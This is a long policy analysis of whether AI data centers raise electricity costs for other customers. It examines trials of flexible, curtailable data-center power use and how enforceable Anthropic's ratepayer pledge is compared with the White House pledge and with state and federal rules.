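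Supporters of flexible data centers sometimes understate how deep the cuts would be. Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* that reducing power use by roughly 25% for up to 200 hours a year could make room for 100 gigawatts of new demand. In the Duke results for 98 gigawatts, however, 71 of the 177 hours require a cut of more than a quarter, and 22 require more than half. In the hour of the record peak, all of the new demand must be cut, because the method doesn't allow total demand to exceed that peak. Slowing some chips would not be enough in those hours, and data centers would need batteries, generators or a near-complete shutdown.

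Tyler Norris, the study's lead author, now works on energy markets at Google, which would benefit if regulators adopted the idea. That is a reason to check the assumptions, but anyone can repeat the calculation because the hourly demand data are public.

### Trials on AI chips

Colangelo and colleagues tested software from Emerald AI, a startup where most of them work, in an Oracle data center in Phoenix in May 2025. The cluster had 256 Nvidia chips running a mix of training, fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and inference. The researchers assigned each job to a tier that limited how much it could be slowed. Jobs in the strictest tier could not be slowed, while in the other tiers a job's average speed over a three-to-six-hour period could fall by up to 10%, 25% or 50%.

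Two local utilities set the requirements. On two days, the cluster had to cut its power use by 25% within 15 minutes, keep it at that level for three hours during peak demand, and then return to normal without a surge. It did so both times. Across 33 experiments, no job slowed down more than it was allowed to.

The test was small and fairly easy. At the chips' usual maximum of 400 watts each, the cluster would draw about 100 kilowatts, so the cut was roughly what a dozen households use at the peak. The researchers had profiled each job beforehand. In three of the four mixes of jobs, the software reduced power only for training and fine-tuning, not for inference.

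*Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test in London. A 130-kilowatt cluster of 96 newer chips ran for five days while the utility National Grid and the research institute EPRI sent it 22 requests, some without warning. The software did not know which jobs would start or finish next. In one test modeled on a 2019 lightning strike, the software reduced power use by about 30% within 40 seconds. In others, it held cuts of 10% to 40% for two to ten hours, and the most important jobs kept running at almost full speed.

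The same group also moved inference between two 80-chip clusters in Virginia and Chicago. They limited the power of the Virginia chips for three hours and sent about 10% of the requests to Chicago. Benchmarking software generated the requests, although the paper calls the traffic "live." Users in Virginia would have waited about 30 milliseconds longer for a response to begin. Both cities are in PJM's territory, so moving work between them can relieve power lines in Virginia but does little to reduce the region's total demand.

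These trials show that the software works on small clusters. It is less certain that a company could make the same cuts during a very large training run, in which tens of thousands of chips work in step on one job. There may be no lower-priority job to pause, and slowing some of the chips can hold up the rest. Sivaram (2026), in *Data centers can be good citizens*, wrote in September that Emerald AI, Nvidia and the data center company Digital Realty would open a flexible site of nearly 100 megawatts in Virginia later in the year, which would be a much larger test. Sivaram is Emerald AI's chief executive and has an interest in the project's success.

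### When a cut lowers other people's bills

Cutting a data center's power use at peak demand saves other customers the most if the grid operator can count on the cut years ahead, when it buys capacity and plans power lines. The operator can then leave that part of the data center's demand out of its plans.

In the earlier auction example, a 500-megawatt data center cost other customers $109.5 million a year. Suppose it agrees to use a quarter less power at the peak. If the grid operator buys capacity for 375 megawatts instead of 500 and the price effect shrinks in proportion, other customers save about $27 million a year. But if the grid operator still plans for 500 megawatts, it buys the same capacity at the same price, and other customers save very little even if the data center makes every cut it promised.

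If data centers had made firm agreements of this kind to cut 6,831 megawatts at the peak, and PJM had counted on those cuts, the region could in principle have closed the gap in its July 2026 auction without a new power plant.

Planners will not grant service based on flexibility they cannot verify, and data center operators lack the data to prove how their sites will behave, according to *Power Access for AI*, an analysis by CSIS, a Washington research institute. In June 2026, Trabish reported in *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed* that utilities and data center companies were still looking for common operating guidelines.

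Google's contracts are the best current example of planning around cuts in data centers' power use. In March, Terrell (2026) announced in *A new milestone for smart, affordable electricity growth* that Google had written a total of one gigawatt of possible cuts into long-term agreements with several US utilities. When a utility needs relief, Google limits or delays some machine learning work so the utility can meet peak demand with equipment it already has. Terrell, who heads Google's advanced energy work, acknowledged that only certain locations can do this. The announcement does not give the number of hours or the results of any cuts so far.

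A badly designed reward can save a data center money without helping anyone else. In Texas, large customers pay for transmission partly according to how much power they use at the system's seasonal peaks, and Norris and colleagues note that this charge can exceed 30% of a customer's annual bill. A data center with a $75 million annual bill would save more than $22 million if it avoided a charge of that size by cutting its use at those peaks. But the existing lines would cost the same, so other customers would pay what the data center avoided. They gain only if the cuts prevent enough new construction to offset that increase.

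Cutting power use at the peak also leaves some of the price increase in place. In the earlier Texas example, a data center that switched off completely during the 60 hours when supply was tightest would still cost other customers $10.4 million by raising prices slightly during the rest of the year.

### Rules that require or reward cuts

Texas's Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, requires customers that use at least 75 megawatts and connect after 2025 to have equipment that lets the utility cut their power when the grid operator orders emergency blackouts. The Mitchell County site is large enough, so the requirement applies there if the site connected after 2025. The law makes it less likely that households will lose power so that a data center can keep running. It does less to limit their bills, because prices have already risen by the time the operator orders blackouts.

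Other rules offer data centers faster grid connections if they accept limits on their power use. In June 2026, FERC told the six regional grid operators it oversees to accommodate large customers that make this trade, according to Sivaram. FERC's David LaCerte warned that the agency would dictate solutions if the operators did not act, Howland (2026) reported in *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*. The operators filed their responses in November, and Howland notes that some of the proposals focus on flexible demand. In September, Texas's grid operator was also finalizing rules that would let data centers connect sooner if the operator can control their demand. A permitting bill in the US Senate would explicitly let states make limits on power use a condition of service.

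### Whether chips are too expensive to leave idle

AI chips cost so much that their owners want to run them constantly. A rough calculation shows how many hours of reduced power use the owners could still afford.

In the London trial, each chip and its share of the other equipment used about 1.35 kilowatts, so one megawatt runs about 740 chips. Assuming a chip rents for $4 an hour, switching off a megawatt for an hour loses about $2,950 of computing. At PJM's latest capacity price, a data center saves about $118,600 a year for each megawatt that PJM can leave out of its plans. The saving exceeds the loss as long as the cuts total fewer than 40 full hours a year.

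The answer changes considerably with the value of computing:

| Value of computing | Loss from switching off 1 MW for an hour | Hours a year before the loss exceeds the saving |
|---|---|---|
| $11 billion a year per GW, roughly Anthropic's revenue in early 2026 | $1,260 | 94 |
| $4 an hour per chip | $2,950 | 40 |
| $100 billion a year per GW, SemiAnalysis's estimate | $11,400 | 10 |

The Duke study's smallest cuts are equivalent to 22 hours of full shutdown a year, so they would pay for themselves in the first two cases but not in the third. This assumes that the chips stop completely. Slowing them is cheaper, because a modest cut in power often reduces speed by a smaller percentage. Batteries may be cheaper still. Cutting 25 megawatts for 100 hours a year would lose about $7.4 million of computing, so the $20 million battery would pay for itself in less than three years if it could cover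 most of those hours.

Anthropic's pledge gives it another reason to cut power use at peak demand. In the auction example, each megawatt of a data center's demand adds about $47,000 a year to its own capacity costs and $219,000 to other customers' costs. If an hour of chip time is worth $4, a company that paid only its own bill would benefit from cutting power for up to 16 hours a year, compared with up to 90 hours if it also repaid the other customers.

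The largest reward for cutting power use at peak demand is an earlier opening. Opening a year early gives a data center up to 8,760 more hours of computing. If it gives up the equivalent of 44 full hours a year in exchange, as in the Duke study's 0.5% case, it would take almost 200 years to lose as much computing as it gained.

Data centers have traditionally aimed to be available 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year, but attitudes have changed. *OpenAI pledges data center power cuts* (Geman, 2026) quotes John McCarrick, OpenAI's head of energy policy, who recalled another company defending that standard a year ago and said, "I don't think anybody's doing that now." OpenAI had already promised to cut power use by up to a gigawatt at a campus it is planning in Effingham County, Georgia, when the grid needs relief. In November it announced a program that aims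 to extend such commitments nationwide.

### Anthropic's curtailment systems and grid tools

Anthropic has disclosed much less than Google or OpenAI. In the February pledge, it said it was investing in curtailment systems and "grid optimization tools", but did not describe either. The tools could be sensors that measure how much power a line can safely carry in the day's weather, or software that steers power around overloaded lines. Such tools can postpone the need for a new line, though the utility usually has to install and run them.

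Anthropic's only known later step was joining the AI Energy Management Alliance, which Google, Nvidia and Emerald AI launched in September. The alliance wants regulators to give flexible data centers faster and larger connections. Harder (2026) reported in *Tech giants launch flexible-power coalition for data centers* that Sivaram thinks sites should qualify only if their cuts are "verifiable and enforceable". Membership does not show that Anthropic has agreed to any cuts of its own.

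Anthropic's leases could complicate such an agreement. The landlord usually holds the utility contract, but it could promise a cut only if Anthropic had agreed to slow its work or one of them had installed batteries. Some of these landlords used to mine Bitcoin, which is much easier to interrupt than AI work. Norris and colleagues mention a Texas mining company that at times cut its power use by 95% and in one month earned more from those cuts than from mining. When AI computers replace mining machines on the same grid connection, the region can lose a customer that was willing to switch off.

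Google's agreements give Anthropic some precedents to follow. One is with Entergy Arkansas, a sister company of the utility that will supply Anthropic's Louisiana site. Another is with Indiana Michigan Power, which supplies Amazon's New Carlisle campus. The three sites Anthropic has named have a combined demand of about a gigawatt. If they could match the Phoenix result, they could cut their demand by about 250 megawatts at peak times.

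## Holding a company to the promise

If Anthropic failed to pay for a grid upgrade or refund a price increase, most of the people who lost money could not force it to pay. The February pledge is a statement on the company's website. It becomes enforceable only when someone writes the same commitment into a contract, a tariff or a law.

### From a blog post to a binding term

In the earlier example of a $300 million grid connection, the equipment cost $36 million a year and the data center paid only $8 million of that through ordinary rates. Under its pledge, Anthropic would also pay the other $28 million. Suppose it does so for three years and then stops.

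| Where the promise appears | Who can demand the $28 million | What they can do | Who can change the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blog post | Probably nobody | Criticize the company | Anthropic, at any time |
| Utility contract | The utility | Bill the customer, claim its collateral or cut off service | The utility and the customer, sometimes with the regulator's approval |
| Tariff | The utility, which has to charge the approved rate | The same, and charge the next tenant too | The state regulator, after a public proceeding |
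| Statute | Usually the regulator | Issue orders, and fines if the law allows them | The legislature |

A contract binds only the companies that sign it, and at Anthropic's sites the landlord usually signs. Households can still be well protected if the landlord's contract includes the full $36 million. If Anthropic stops reimbursing the cost, the landlord still owes it and has to pursue Anthropic under the lease. If the landlord goes bankrupt, the utility can claim the collateral.

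Another advantage of a tariff is that a utility can't quietly waive it. A utility may agree to a lower charge in a private contract to keep a large customer, but under a tariff it generally has to charge every customer in a class the rate its regulator approved.

### Who could make Anthropic pay

A household would struggle to win a lawsuit. Courts generally enforce promises made in exchange for something, and ratepayers gave Anthropic nothing for its pledge. Courts make exceptions for people who reasonably relied on a promise and lost money as a result, but most households would have used the same electricity anyway. At ten cents a month, a household would also be suing over only $1.20 a year. A class action for all of PJM's households could seek about $31 million a year, but the lawyers would have to prove how much Anthropic's data centers had raised the price.

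Suing the utility would probably fail too, because US courts rarely order refunds of rates that a regulator has approved. Households have a better chance in the rate case, where a state consumer advocate or a group such as Indiana's Citizens Action Coalition can argue that the data center should pay more.

The utility can collect whatever its contract says the data center customer owes. It has less reason to ask for more, since it can usually recover the rest from its other customers. An ordinary service contract covers only the customer's own bill, so the utility could not claim a refund for other customers' price increases unless the parties had added a clause covering them.

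State regulators set utilities' rates and have no general power to punish a company for breaking a promise on its website. They have the most influence before a data center opens, when the developer needs them to approve a contract. They can then insist on a charge that covers the full cost of the connection. Anthropic could help by submitting its pledge in the proceeding for each site and asking the regulator to make it a condition of approval. Anthropic would owe nothing more than it has already promised, but the pledge would be enforceable.

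Local governments also have influence at this stage because they can refuse zoning or permits. Local opposition blocked or stalled at least 48 data center projects in 2025, representing $156 billion in potential investment, according to the Brookings Institution commentary *The pledge to protect ratepayers from AI data center costs needs enforcement* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026). A county could ask for payment terms before approving a site, but it could do little for households elsewhere in the same electricity market.

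### What shareholders can do

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, raising around $81 billion in what Worland calls the biggest initial public offering ever. Global Data Center Hub reports that the prospectus repeats the commitment to cover price increases and grid costs. That gives the promise some legal weight, because investors can sue over materially false statements in a prospectus.

Such a lawsuit would compensate investors, not ratepayers. It would also be hard to win if Anthropic had meant the promise when it filed the prospectus and changed its mind later. And shareholders have little reason to complain about an unpaid refund, because it would have come out of the company's profits. They would lose money mainly if the broken promise became a scandal or made it harder to get new sites approved. Anthropic warned investors of a similar risk, saying it might face more scrutiny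 from "the investment community and the local communities in which we operate" (quoted in Heatmap News' *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Is Worried About Data Center Power, ESG Backlash*, 2026).

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that this requires it to balance stockholders' financial interests with its public benefit purpose and "the best interests of those materially affected by our conduct". Ratepayers are arguably among those affected. But Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, lets only stockholders sue to enforce this duty, and in a listed company they need to hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth. Directors also have wide discretion over how to balance these interests.

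Outside shareholders can do even less by voting. A company owned by the seven founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, can choose a majority of the board. In practice, the founders and the trustees are the people within the company's structure who could insist that Anthropic pay.

### What the federal government can do

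The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, and it has used this power against companies that broke their privacy policies. A case over Anthropic's electricity pledge would be harder because the commission would normally have to show that the promise mattered to customers' decisions, which is easier for a privacy policy than for a pledge about other people's bills. The commission would have a stronger case if Anthropic said it had paid refunds when it hadn't.

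FERC can change the rules for wholesale markets and transmission, so it could make data centers pay more in future. It has no obvious power to enforce a voluntary refund.

The president has even less to enforce against Anthropic, which has not signed the White House pledge. The pledge is voluntary even for the companies that signed. The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* says the commitments "effectuate the national policy of the United States" and describes the companies as guaranteeing that household costs will not rise, but it creates no fine, no inspector and no right for households to sue. The president could still put pressure on a company in other ways, such as by criticizing it publicly.

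### How the pledges compare

Microsoft and OpenAI had made their own commitments in January. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced a five-part plan called "Building Community-First AI Infrastructure". When both companies signed the White House pledge in March, Smith spoke of ensuring that data centers "don't contribute to higher electricity prices for consumers". Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, promised to pay "our own way on energy" so that its operations would not raise bills for "local residents", according to the White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down*.

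Lightcap's wording is narrower than Anthropic's, because most of the people who pay higher prices may not be local. However, OpenAI has also signed the White House pledge, which refers to American consumers in general. That pledge's terms are therefore the fairest basis for comparing Microsoft and OpenAI with Anthropic.

| | Anthropic's February pledge | White House pledge, signed by Microsoft and OpenAI |
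|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Data centers developed with partners for Anthropic's own work, but not yet leased capacity | The signers' data centers, with no separate rule for leased capacity |
| New supply | "Will work to" add net-new generation | Will build, bring or buy new supply and pay its full cost |
| Grid costs | 100% of the upgrades needed to interconnect | All new delivery upgrades required, including "adequate network upgrade costs" |
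| Price effects | Will estimate and cover them until new generation is running | A general promise to protect consumers from price hikes, with no refunds |
| Unused power | No commitment | Will pay for power and equipment whether or not they use it |
| Reporting | Will share updates, with no schedule or required contents | None |
| Penalties | None | None |

Anthropic's pledge is better than the White House pledge on price effects because Anthropic promised to cover price increases that other customers face before a new power plant opens. A company could say it had kept the White House pledge because it paid for the plant, even if other customers had paid higher prices in the meantime.

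The White House pledge handles stranded costs better than Anthropic's does. In the earlier example of a $200 million upgrade, a customer that left after five years would leave $157 million unpaid. A company that signed the White House pledge and kept its word would go on paying. Anthropic promised to pay through its monthly charges and did not say what would happen if those charges stopped. Stranded costs are a real risk for the industry. Klaus and MacCarthy cite an estimate by the research firm Sightline Climate that as much as half of the large data center capacity announced for 2026 might never materialize.

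The two commitments are similar on grid costs. "Adequate" is vague, so a signer could argue that a small contribution to a regional line was adequate. Anthropic's "100%" makes that argument harder, although the company would still have to decide which upgrades its data centers made necessary.

### Anthropic's absence from the White House pledge

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the White House pledge on 4 March. Anthropic did not attend. SiliconANGLE's *Big tech companies sign Trump's voluntary pledge to protect Americans* (2026) called its absence unsurprising because the company was in a dispute with the administration. Anthropic had refused to lift restrictions that kept the Defense Department from using its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's tools and designated the company a "supply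 chain risk". The dispute plausibly explains Anthropic's absence, but that is the article's inference. Anthropic certainly did not object to the principle of paying, since it had published a similar promise three weeks earlier. Plautz noticed the resemblance in February, when the White House agreement was still a draft.

On 23 July, Trump announced more than 200 additional signers, including 23 governors, more than 150 electricity sellers and 29 data center developers, according to MeriTalk. Anthropic was not among them. By late November, the full list in the White House's *Data centers pay their way. Ratepayers pay theirs* covered more than 300 organizations and still did not include Anthropic. It also did not include Fluidstack, Cipher Mining, TeraWulf or Hut 8, which develop or run the three sites Anthropic has named.

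Anthropic's largest suppliers signed the White House pledge. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX's AI unit, xAI, account for about 13 of the 14.8 gigawatts in The Information's count of Anthropic's contracts, while Anthropic's own February pledge directly covers roughly 8% of its contracted power. If those suppliers kept their word, other customers would not pay for the power lines and substations that serve Claude in their US data centers. But nobody has promised to reimburse customers for the higher electricity prices caused by those data centers' demand, which are probably the larger cost in a tight market.

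Several of the utilities involved have also signed, including Entergy, which will supply the Louisiana site, and Indiana Michigan Power, which supplies Amazon's New Carlisle campus. The governors of Texas and Louisiana have signed, but New York's has not. Democratic governors said the White House had not contacted them, according to *Trump expands data center power price pledge* (Guillén, 2026).

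The governors made a weaker promise than the companies. In an addendum to the pledge, they agreed to implement its principles "to the greatest extent possible in our respective positions". A governor can propose a law and, in some states, appoint regulators, but usually can't order a utility commission to change a rate.

The White House says the signers deliver 80% of the power used by American homes and businesses and that the pledge protects 263 million people. The signers' share of power delivered does not show that their customers are safe from price increases, because a utility that signs can still buy from a market where data centers have raised the price.

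The agreements listed in the White House's *President Trump’s Ratepayer Protection Pledge Secures American AI Dominance, Protects Consumers* (2026) are more persuasive. In Indiana, NiSource's agreements with Amazon and Alphabet should return at least $1.4 billion to customers over 15 years, or about $93 million a year. In Louisiana, Meta has agreed to pay the full cost of connecting a data center. Any such savings come from contracts with utilities, and the public often can't check them. For example, Amazon's terms with NIPSCO, a utility owned by NiSource, are secret.

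### Binding federal rules

Members of Congress have proposed several laws that would replace voluntary promises. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Guaranteeing Rate Insulation from Data Centers Act on 11 February, the day Anthropic published its pledge. Senator Adam Schiff's Energy Cost Fairness and Reliability Act would give large customers priority for grid connections only if they met conditions similar to those in the White House pledge.

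In April, a House energy subcommittee held a hearing on seven bills. Both parties supported the Ratepayer Protection Act, which Kathy Castor, a Democrat, and Gabe Evans, a Republican, introduced in June. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the full committee, said of the White House pledge, "we want to put [it] into statute".

According to *White House Expands Data Center Ratepayer Pledge* (Patel, 2026), Congress was still working on these protections in late July. Any bill not passed by the time this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

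FERC has moved faster. Its June order on connecting large customers gave the regional grid operators 60 days to respond. Its chair, Laura Swett, had said the agency would "push right up to [the] edge" of its authority. But the order's main purpose is to connect data centers sooner.

In another federal effort, the administration and governors in the PJM region agreed in January on a plan for more than $15 billion of new power plants. According to EPA (2026), data centers would have to pay for the plants built for them whether or not they used the power. PJM's November proposal for an extra capacity auction, which needs FERC's approval, would be one way to build for unmet demand.

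### Binding state rules

Klaus and MacCarthy argue that real enforcement has to come from the states, because state commissions set retail rates and divide costs among customers. By 20 February 2026, legislators in 30 states had filed more than 300 data center bills, 18 of which would create a separate rate class for very large users. Few states have adopted anything as broad as the White House pledge.

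Virginia has one of the clearest rules. In November 2025, its State Corporation Commission created a rate class for customers that need at least 25 megawatts. These customers must sign contracts for at least 14 years, provide collateral worth millions of dollars per megawatt, and pay for at least 85% of the transmission and distribution they contract for and at least 60% of the generation.

The lower share for generation can leave part of its cost uncovered. Suppose a data center reserves 100 megawatts, the utility builds that much generation, and the data center then uses nothing. The data center still pays for 60 megawatts. At the construction cost implied by Moody's figures and a 12% annual charge, the other 40 megawatts would cost about $11.5 million a year. If the utility can't sell that power elsewhere, its other customers could have to pay. Travis Kavulla, a former chairman of Montana's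 utility commission, has suggested that Virginia may need to adjust the rates to reflect all the costs data centers impose.

Ohio's tariff for AEP Ohio has a similar 85% minimum. Klaus and MacCarthy report that the state also requires large customers to reimburse the utility for 100% of "build-out" costs. Texas makes large customers pay up front for their grid connections, but its legislature rejected a requirement for separate rates, which leaves the price effect on households largely unaddressed.

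Pennsylvania is trying to use a tax break to enforce its standards for data centers. In June, Governor Josh Shapiro announced standards under which developers would pay the full cost of new generation built for them. He wants a law that would let only data centers meeting the standards claim the state's sales tax exemption, which should be worth more than $517 million a year to the industry by 2030–31. This would let the state refuse a company the exemption instead of taking it to court. California and Georgia have done less. California ordered a study of cost shifts in 2025, and Georgia's legislature considered but did not pass a ban on charging other customers for data center costs.

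Virginia's and Ohio's rules don't apply to any of the three sites Anthropic has named. At those sites, households' protection depends on the rules in Texas, New York and Louisiana and on contracts that the public mostly can't read.

State rules also work much better for grid costs than for price effects that cross state borders. FERC could change the regional rules. Until it does, a voluntary refund like the one Anthropic offered may be the only kind available.

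### The case against voluntary pledges

Early coverage of Anthropic's pledge was cautious. Fast Company's *Anthropic has vowed to pay for electricity price hikes* (2026) called the plan "short on details" in its headline. In The Verge's *Anthropic says it’ll try to keep its data centers from raising electricity*, Calma presented the company as the latest to make such a promise in the face of a "growing backlash".

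Critics of the White House pledge see it mainly as publicity. Trump himself described it as "PR help", as Boak (2026) reports in *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills*. Guillén reports that environmentalists and others consider it more of a photo opportunity. John Quigley, of the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy, said the administration has to prove that it is "more than just a stunt".

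Jon Gordon, of the clean energy trade group Advanced Energy United, raised the more practical objection that a company can be willing to pay for a power plant and still wait years for it while prices rise. This applies to any promise of new supply, voluntary or not. Anthropic's offer to cover price effects would address this problem if the company pays.

The White House has responded to doubts about enforcement by pointing out that utilities, developers and governors have now joined technology companies in signing. That helps because they can write the commitments into contracts and rates. But the pledge is voluntary, so it is no easier to enforce against a utility than against a technology company.

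The pledges are of doubtful value even as publicity. In a Gallup poll that Klaus and MacCarthy cite, seven in ten Americans opposed building data centers. Half of those opponents mentioned the use of resources as a reason, but only 15% mentioned energy costs. A company that hoped to win over its neighbors with a promise about bills might later decide that the promise was not worth the money.

### The case for voluntary pledges

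The main argument for a pledge is speed. Anthropic could have started paying on the day it published its promise, while a tariff or a law can take years. A company can also promise things that regulators cannot easily order, such as refunds across state borders.

Some supporters prefer voluntary commitments in principle. Juan Londoño, of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, praised the White House pledge for letting companies choose whether to invest in generation, pay for upgrades or negotiate rates. This flexibility is useful because data centers in Texas and Louisiana affect other customers differently. The law firm Perkins Coie's *White House and Leading AI Companies Commit to Ratepayer Protection* describes the administration's approach as "industry self-commitment rather than new statutory mandates".

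Pledges can also make binding rules easier to adopt. Guthrie wants to turn the White House pledge into law, and Schiff's bill borrows much from it. A company that has publicly agreed to pay for unused power will find it awkward to tell a regulator that a minimum payment is unfair. Klaus and MacCarthy think the pledge has created a workable basis for regulation. They propose that the national association of utility commissioners or an independent body write a model tariff for states to adopt. Brookings, which published their commentary, receives donations from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, but Klaus and MacCarthy say the donations did not influence it.

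Those four companies opposed Ohio's tariff settlement before they signed the White House pledge. A good test of this argument is whether they now support similar terms in other states. If they do, the pledge has had an effect. The test for Anthropic is whether it asks regulators to impose binding terms on it at its own sites.

### What an outside checker would need

Anthropic promised in February to share updates, but the web page with the pledge still had none on 30 October. The prospectus repeated the pledge that month, but that does not show the company has paid.

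Outside groups such as Better Data Center Project can piece together some of the facts from Anthropic's computing contracts. To find out whether Anthropic was keeping its promise, a checker would need these documents:

- **A list of covered sites**, with the size, opening date, landlord and utility of each. Anthropic has this information and could publish it most easily.
- **The connection study for each site**, along with later changes to the list of upgrades and their final cost. The utility has these.
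- **The contract with the utility**, including the minimum payment, length, collateral and exit fee. State regulators often hold a copy, but companies can ask them to keep parts of it secret.
- **The parts of Anthropic's leases that cover electricity**, to confirm that it reimburses the landlord for grid costs and still owes them if it leaves early.
- **Utility bills and payment records**, with the extra charge for upgrades shown separately from ordinary electricity.
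- **The price-effect calculation**, with prices in both scenarios, the area and years covered, and the rule for dividing costs among several data centers.
- **Proof that refunds reached customers**, such as a regulator's order and the utility's record of credits on bills.
- **Contracts for new generation**, with evidence that the plant needed Anthropic's money, the date it started running and its hourly output.
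- **Hourly power use at each data center**, together with the grid operator's requests for cuts, to show whether the site reduced its demand when it mattered.

Some of these documents contain prices that Anthropic and its partners have good reasons to keep private. An independent auditor could read the full versions and publish the totals for each site, as long as Anthropic did not control which sites the auditor examined or what the auditor could report.
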